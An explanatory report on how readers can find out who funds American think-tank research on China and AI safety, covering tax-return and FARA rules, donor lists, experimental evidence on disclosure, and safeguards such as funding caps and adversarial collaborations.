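Readers who want to know who paid for a report on China depend more on what funders and grantees choose to publish than on American law. Foundations must list their grants, but think tanks may keep donors' names private, and the disclosure rules for congressional witnesses and foreign agents mainly cover foreign money. Knowing the funder's name is also of limited help, because people are bad at judging how much to discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest.

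### What American law requires

American tax law puts most of the duty to disclose on the funder. A private foundation, such as Good Ventures, must list every grant it pays, with the recipient, amount and purpose, on Form 990-PF, an annual return that anyone can read. A think tank that receives the money files Form 990. It reports its larger donors, generally those who gave at least $5,000, to the tax authorities in an attachment called Schedule B, but may remove their names from the public copy. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped California from requiring every charity that raises money there to give the state its unredacted Schedule B.

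A foundation's return may appear long after the grant it reports. If a foundation that uses the calendar year made a grant in January 2025, its return would be due in May 2026, or in November 2026 with an extension. By then the grant would be 22 months old, and the research it paid for might already have influenced a negotiation.

A donor can also avoid the public return by using a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity lists the grants on its own return, often among thousands of others, without naming who recommended them. Jaan Tallinn's $600,000 gift to the research group Epoch AI in January 2025 came from such a fund, and readers know it was his because he and Epoch chose to disclose it. A wealthy person who gives money directly does not have to publish anything.

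Advocacy groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can also keep their donors secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes an AI safety group, Public First Action, that passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to political committees. The committees would have had to name those donors if the donors had given to them directly. No engagement research group is known to have received money this way. But the case shows that some safety-oriented donors prefer anonymity when the law allows it, even though the group they supported campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

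Experts who testify before the House of Representatives on behalf of non-governmental organisations must disclose, on a form, any federal grants and contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing and date from the previous 36 months. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. Sheehan could therefore testify about Chinese AI policy without mentioning Open Philanthropy's grant to his project. Holden Karnofsky, testifying while on Open Philanthropy's board, would probably have had to report his seat but not the grant. The Senate has no equivalent rule that covers all its committees.

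Brookings publishes a list of its donors, which the House form does not require. It warns that some of the money may relate to subjects on which its scholars testify, but does not say which donors gave that money.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political or public relations work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. A foreign principal can be an individual as well as a government, so Tallinn, who is Estonian, could in theory be one. But a grantee becomes his agent only by acting at his request or under his direction or control, which an ordinary research grant does not involve. The act also exempts genuine academic and scientific work. An American dialogue organiser is more likely to have to register because of work for a Chinese partner than because of a donor's grant. If the organiser lobbied Congress at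 a Chinese university's request, FARA might apply regardless of who paid for the meeting. Brookings forbids its staff to do anything that would require registration.

Of these rules, only the one for foundations' tax returns would reliably reveal an American philanthropy's grant for research on China, but it would not show which reports the grant paid for.

Recent changes and proposals have mostly concerned foreign influence. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. The next month the House passed the DETERRENT Act, which would lower the threshold at which American universities must report foreign gifts from $250,000 to $50,000, and make them report gifts of any size from China and a few other countries. It would not affect gifts from American donors. No federal law passed in 2025 or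 2026 is known to make think tanks name their American donors.

### Funders' databases

Funders' voluntary disclosures appear sooner than tax returns and are often more detailed. Good Ventures gives the month, amount, length, purpose and project leader of its 2025 grant to Carnegie. But its entry for the Safe AI Forum combines two grants into one total and describes their purpose in a few words. Readers cannot tell from it which grant was larger, or whether either came before a particular IDAIS meeting.

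Organisations' names are another obstacle. The Packard Foundation lists its grants for IDAIS under the Safe AI Forum's legal name, "SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute", which someone searching for "Safe AI Forum" could miss. Gifts from before 2025 may appear under FAR.AI, the forum's host at the time. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is still part of Rethink Priorities, and a foundation's tax return might name only the parent. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, so readers have to search for both names.

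Even so, funders' databases sometimes contain information that grantees leave out. IAPS says that all its money comes from non-profit philanthropies and individuals and that it refuses money from for-profit organisations, but it names no donor in its account of its funding. Open Philanthropy reports granting the institute $2,916,898 for salaries, other operating costs and training. Open Philanthropy (2024) lists a further $828,049 in April of that year. With the $755,000 that Tallinn's two competitive rounds recommended for IAPS, the disclosed total is about $4.5 million, of which Open Philanthropy's share is 83 per cent. The institute's assurance that it takes no corporate money is useful, but readers would learn more about its financial independence from that percentage.

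Databases also leave out gifts that a funder arranges but does not make. Each donor that Coefficient Giving advises can decide whether to publish its grants. If a donor funded a dialogue because Coefficient Giving recommended it, the grant might not appear in any public list, and the dialogue would look more independent of Coefficient Giving than it was.

### Grantees' funding pages

Epoch AI, which collects data on progress in AI, discloses more than most organisations. Its *Our Funding* gives the date and amount of nearly every donation of at least $70,000. An earlier version listed only those above $100,000, and the lower threshold added gifts of $80,000 and $85,000 from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio to the list. Epoch also names clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government, but doesn't say what they paid, and it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000.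 It also discloses that it invests in AI and semiconductor shares.

Epoch's disclosures let readers, including critics, work out how much it depends on its main donor. Its listed donations with stated amounts come to about $50.1 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, or 96 per cent. A single grant in October 2026 accounted for $22.7 million of that. Including fees and small gifts would lower the percentage, but probably not by much. Disclosing the donations does not make Epoch any less dependent on Coefficient Giving.

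A $70,000 disclosure threshold suits an organisation of Epoch's size but could leave much of the funding for engagement research undisclosed, since a $50,000 grant might pay for an entire report. The Niskanen Center (2025), a Washington think tank, lists current gifts of $10,000 or more with their amounts, start and end dates and the department that receives them. It updates the list monthly but allows some donors to remain anonymous.

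Older and larger think tanks usually publish donations in ranges. The Carnegie Endowment also names the programmes each donor supports. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as a supporter of a US–China dialogue on AI. This is another dialogue with a backer outside effective altruism, although Schmidt Futures gave Carnegie less than $100,000 in that financial year. Carnegie's donors also include companies with a stake in AI policy. OpenAI gave Carnegie's technology programme $100,000 to $249,999, and Nvidia, whose chips are subject to export controls, gave Carnegie $25,000 to $99,999.

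Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures appears on that list, even though Open Philanthropy's first grant to Sheehan's project was meant to last two years from March 2022. The omission may be innocent, because Carnegie lists cash received between July 2023 and June 2024, and Open Philanthropy could have paid the whole grant in 2022. Still, a reader who checked only that year's report would wrongly conclude that Carnegie had no connection with Open Philanthropy.

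Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) gives the range of each donor's contributions but not their purpose. It places the Minderoo Foundation, one of the two funders Brookings had named for its dialogue with Tsinghua, among donors of $1 million to $2 million in the year to June 2025. Minderoo was therefore still giving to Brookings after 2024, but the money may have been for something other than the dialogue. The other funder, the Berggruen Institute, is not on the list.

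Twelve anonymous donors each gave Brookings $100,000 or more in a year, for a total of at least $5.25 million based on the minimum of each donor's range. Brookings does not let companies or governments give anonymously, which rules out the donors with the most obvious interests, but the twelve could include an individual or a foundation with a safety-oriented purpose. The Brookings (2026) list for July to December 2025 has two more anonymous entries between $1 million and $2 million.

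The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving among donors of more than $1 million without giving the purpose of the money, so a reader might suspect that Coefficient Giving funded the council's China research when it paid for something else. CFG, a European think tank, names each of its supporters, but some of them, including the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, often pass on money from other donors, so readers may never learn whose money it was.

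| Organisation | Names its donors | Amounts | Purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Yes, from $70,000 | Exact for nearly all donations; none for clients | Yes |
| Niskanen Center | Yes, from $10,000, with some anonymous | Exact | By department |
| Carnegie | Yes, with rare exceptions | Ranges | By programme |
| Brookings | Yes, with some anonymous | Ranges | No |
| Atlantic Council | Yes, with some anonymous | Ranges | No |
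| IAPS | No | None | No |
| Safe AI Forum | No list found | None | No |

Outside databases can save readers time but cannot fill these gaps. The Quincy Institute built its tracker of 50 American think tanks from their own annual reports and donor lists, so the tracker omits any grant that a think tank did not list there.

### Tracing one report to its funder

Sheehan and Singer's article on Framework 2.0 is among the easier cases to trace, because both the funder and the project leader are publicly named. Tracing the article to its funding still takes about four steps.

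The reader first looks for a funding statement in the article and finds none. Next is Carnegie's donor list, which would at best give a range for the amount Open Philanthropy donated and connect it with a programme employing many people. The reader must then search the databases of likely funders, which requires knowing that Open Philanthropy is one and that Good Ventures publishes some of its grants. Finally, the reader must match the grant to the article. Good Ventures' entry names Sheehan and covers the right dates, but it does not list the publications the grant supported. Sheehan may have written the article with this money, other Carnegie money or both.

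The funding behind the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues would take longer to check because its authors had several employers. A reader would need to look up the funding of the Safe AI Forum and GovAI separately, and account for the forum's two names and former host.

One sentence at the end of the article would have made all this work unnecessary, such as "Open Philanthropy supported this research through a two-year grant to Carnegie and did not see the text before publication." Brookings promises to acknowledge a specific funder that makes a report or event possible, but not to disclose whether the funder saw drafts. Carnegie Endowment's *Support Carnegie* states only that donors to particular projects "may be acknowledged" in publications. Many readers see only a downloaded report or a quotation in a briefing, so a line in the text would reach more of them than even the best funding page.

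### Whether disclosure helps readers

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports the best-known experiment on disclosure, which found that disclosure could make matters worse. Students saw several jars of coins briefly and from a distance, then guessed the value of each, earning more for accurate guesses. Before guessing, each received a suggestion from an adviser, another student who had looked at the jar more closely.

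Cain, Loewenstein and Moore divided the pairs into three groups. In the first, the adviser was paid more if the guess was accurate. In the second, the adviser was paid more if the guess was high, and the guesser did not know this. In the third, the adviser had the same incentive as in the second, but the guesser was told about it.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess | Difference |
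|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical, and they subtracted $2.67 more from the advice they received. But the advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the average guess rose by $1.33. The guessers earned less than when the conflict was secret, and the advisers earned more.

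Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects her advice to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate. Advisers may also feel free to pursue their own interests once the other person has been warned. Either could happen in policy research. An author whose report names a safety-oriented funder on the first page might feel less need to point out the weaknesses in her evidence.

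The experiment's conditions are still very different from those at a think tank. Its advisers were students who profited directly from misleading guessers they would never meet again. Sheehan's pay does not depend on how worried he makes Chinese officials sound. He publishes under his own name on a subject where specialists can check his quotations, and he would lose standing if they found him exaggerating.

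Later experiments suggest that the harm from disclosure depends on the circumstances. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure had no harm or benefit. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose a conflict, more of them avoided having one, and their advice was less biased as a result. This is probably the most encouraging result for engagement research, because think tanks can choose their funders. A director who knows that every report will name its donor may turn down a grant that would be embarrassing to explain.

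Readers sometimes discount research too heavily because of who funded it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and in the funder named. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had, regardless of how well the trial was designed. Dismissing every report with safety-oriented funding would be the same mistake, because it would mean rejecting Sheehan and Singer's accurate account of Framework 2.0 along with any weaker work.

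Specialists may also ignore disclosures. In a trial at an American journal of emergency medicine, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which peer reviewers would see the authors' declared conflicts of interest. The 838 reviewers rated the papers much the same either way. On this evidence, disclosure seems worth having, partly because it influences which money researchers accept, but readers probably cannot use it to judge how far off a conclusion is.

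### Safeguards that go beyond disclosure

Other safeguards are meant to change the research itself. Each addresses only some of the ways a funder can affect a study.

| Safeguard | Pressure from the funder | Selection of hopeful researchers | Goals shared with the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on one funder's share | Reduces it | Little effect if the other funders think alike | No effect |
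| General support | Reduces it during the grant | May increase it | No effect |
| Ban on donors' control of the text | Stops direct interference | No effect | No effect |
| Published review by sceptics | Makes its results easier to notice | Partly offsets it | Partly offsets them |
| Joint projects between opponents | Partly offsets it | Offsets it within the project | Offsets them within the project |

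#### Ceilings on one funder's share

Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. Epoch's figures show that a prominent grantee can fall far short of this goal. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) also seeks money from five kinds of source, including federal agencies, foundations and companies, so that it will not depend on any one.

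A ceiling changes the value of each outside gift. If a grantee will accept no more than a share *c* of its budget from its main funder, and that funder is willing to pay up to the limit, each dollar from elsewhere releases this many dollars from the main funder:

*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)

If an organisation caps any one funder at 50 per cent of its budget, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from that funder, which is the informal matching that Coefficient Giving describes. With a 30 per cent cap, each outside dollar lets it accept only 43 cents. Suppose a dialogue organiser with a 50 per cent cap gets $500,000 from Coefficient Giving and $500,000 from others. If one of the others withdraws $200,000, the organiser must also give up $200,000 from Coefficient Giving or break its own rule. The cap therefore gives smaller funders more leverage over the organiser, even as it reduces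 the largest funder's.

The rule has to apply to projects as well as institutions. The annual value of Open Philanthropy's current grant to Sheehan's project is less than 0.5% of the $49.9 million that Carnegie spent in the year to June 2024, so Carnegie could meet a very strict ceiling even if one donor paid for the whole project.

#### General support and endowments

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies and other groups, accepts its main corporate donations only as general support. Its *Transparency and Governance* says this is meant to keep companies from influencing its agenda or particular programmes. Engagement researchers could also ask philanthropies for general support, which would leave the researchers free to change their questions partway through a project.

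General support still runs out, and a donor who dislikes the results can decline to renew it. An endowment gives more protection because the donor cannot take it back. Carnegie drew $17.3 million from its investments in the year to June 2024, more than a third of its operating expenses. Only 6 per cent of the contributions it recorded that year came without donor restrictions, though some of the restrictions concerned timing or the endowment rather than the subject of research. Carnegie could use its own money for a study that its China researchers thought no donor would want. The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford China Policy Lab are not known to have an endowment.

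#### Control of the text

Carnegie forbids donors to approve drafts, choose project participants or influence findings. The ban on choosing participants is valuable for a track 2 dialogue, where the guest list can matter more than the final statement. Before taking on a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in California promises independent control of sponsored work in its *Intellectual Independence Policy*.

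These are public promises by the recipients, and a grant agreement would be better evidence. One small grantee, a student-founded AI safety group in the Netherlands called AISIG, has quoted part of its agreement. It required AISIG to send Open Philanthropy a report of at least two paragraphs on what it had done with the money, within 30 days of the grant's end. AISIG says that no condition of the grant compromised its independence. Larger grants may have stricter terms, but Carnegie or Coefficient Giving could publish them with little difficulty.

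Clauses like these would not have helped most of the nuclear analysts who told Egeland and Pelopidas that they censored themselves, because an analyst who avoids a topic never produces a draft for the donor to interfere with.

#### Review by sceptics

Ordinary peer review in a small field can leave shared assumptions unchallenged, because reviewers often have the same hopes as authors. An analyst who doubts that Beijing means what it says might have pressed Siddiqui and colleagues to rate concern about weapons separately from concern about loss of control.

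A funder could pay for two reviewers from outside its usual circle and let them publish signed comments with the report. The author should not choose them alone, since an author can usually find a mild sceptic who will be polite. Reviewers also see only what the author has written down. To check whether a team left out discouraging interviews, they would need the interview notes, and officials who spoke in confidence may not agree to share those.

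#### Joint projects between opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what would count as evidence for each side. The Forecasting Research Institute, which has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, used this method to study the risk of AI catastrophe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discussed their reasons over eight weeks. The typical worried participant's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the typical sceptic's barely changed, rising from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

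The participants remained far from agreement, but they identified events in the next few years that would change their minds. A similar project on China could pair one of Sheehan's colleagues with a CNAS analyst who works on the threat from Chinese AI. The two might agree on a list of Chinese documents, code them separately, and each forecast whether, by the end of 2028, Beijing will require companies to test advanced models for loss of control. CNAS has also received money from Open Philanthropy, so in a stricter version the second analyst would come from an organisation with no safety-oriented donors, and a public research agency would pay for both analysts.
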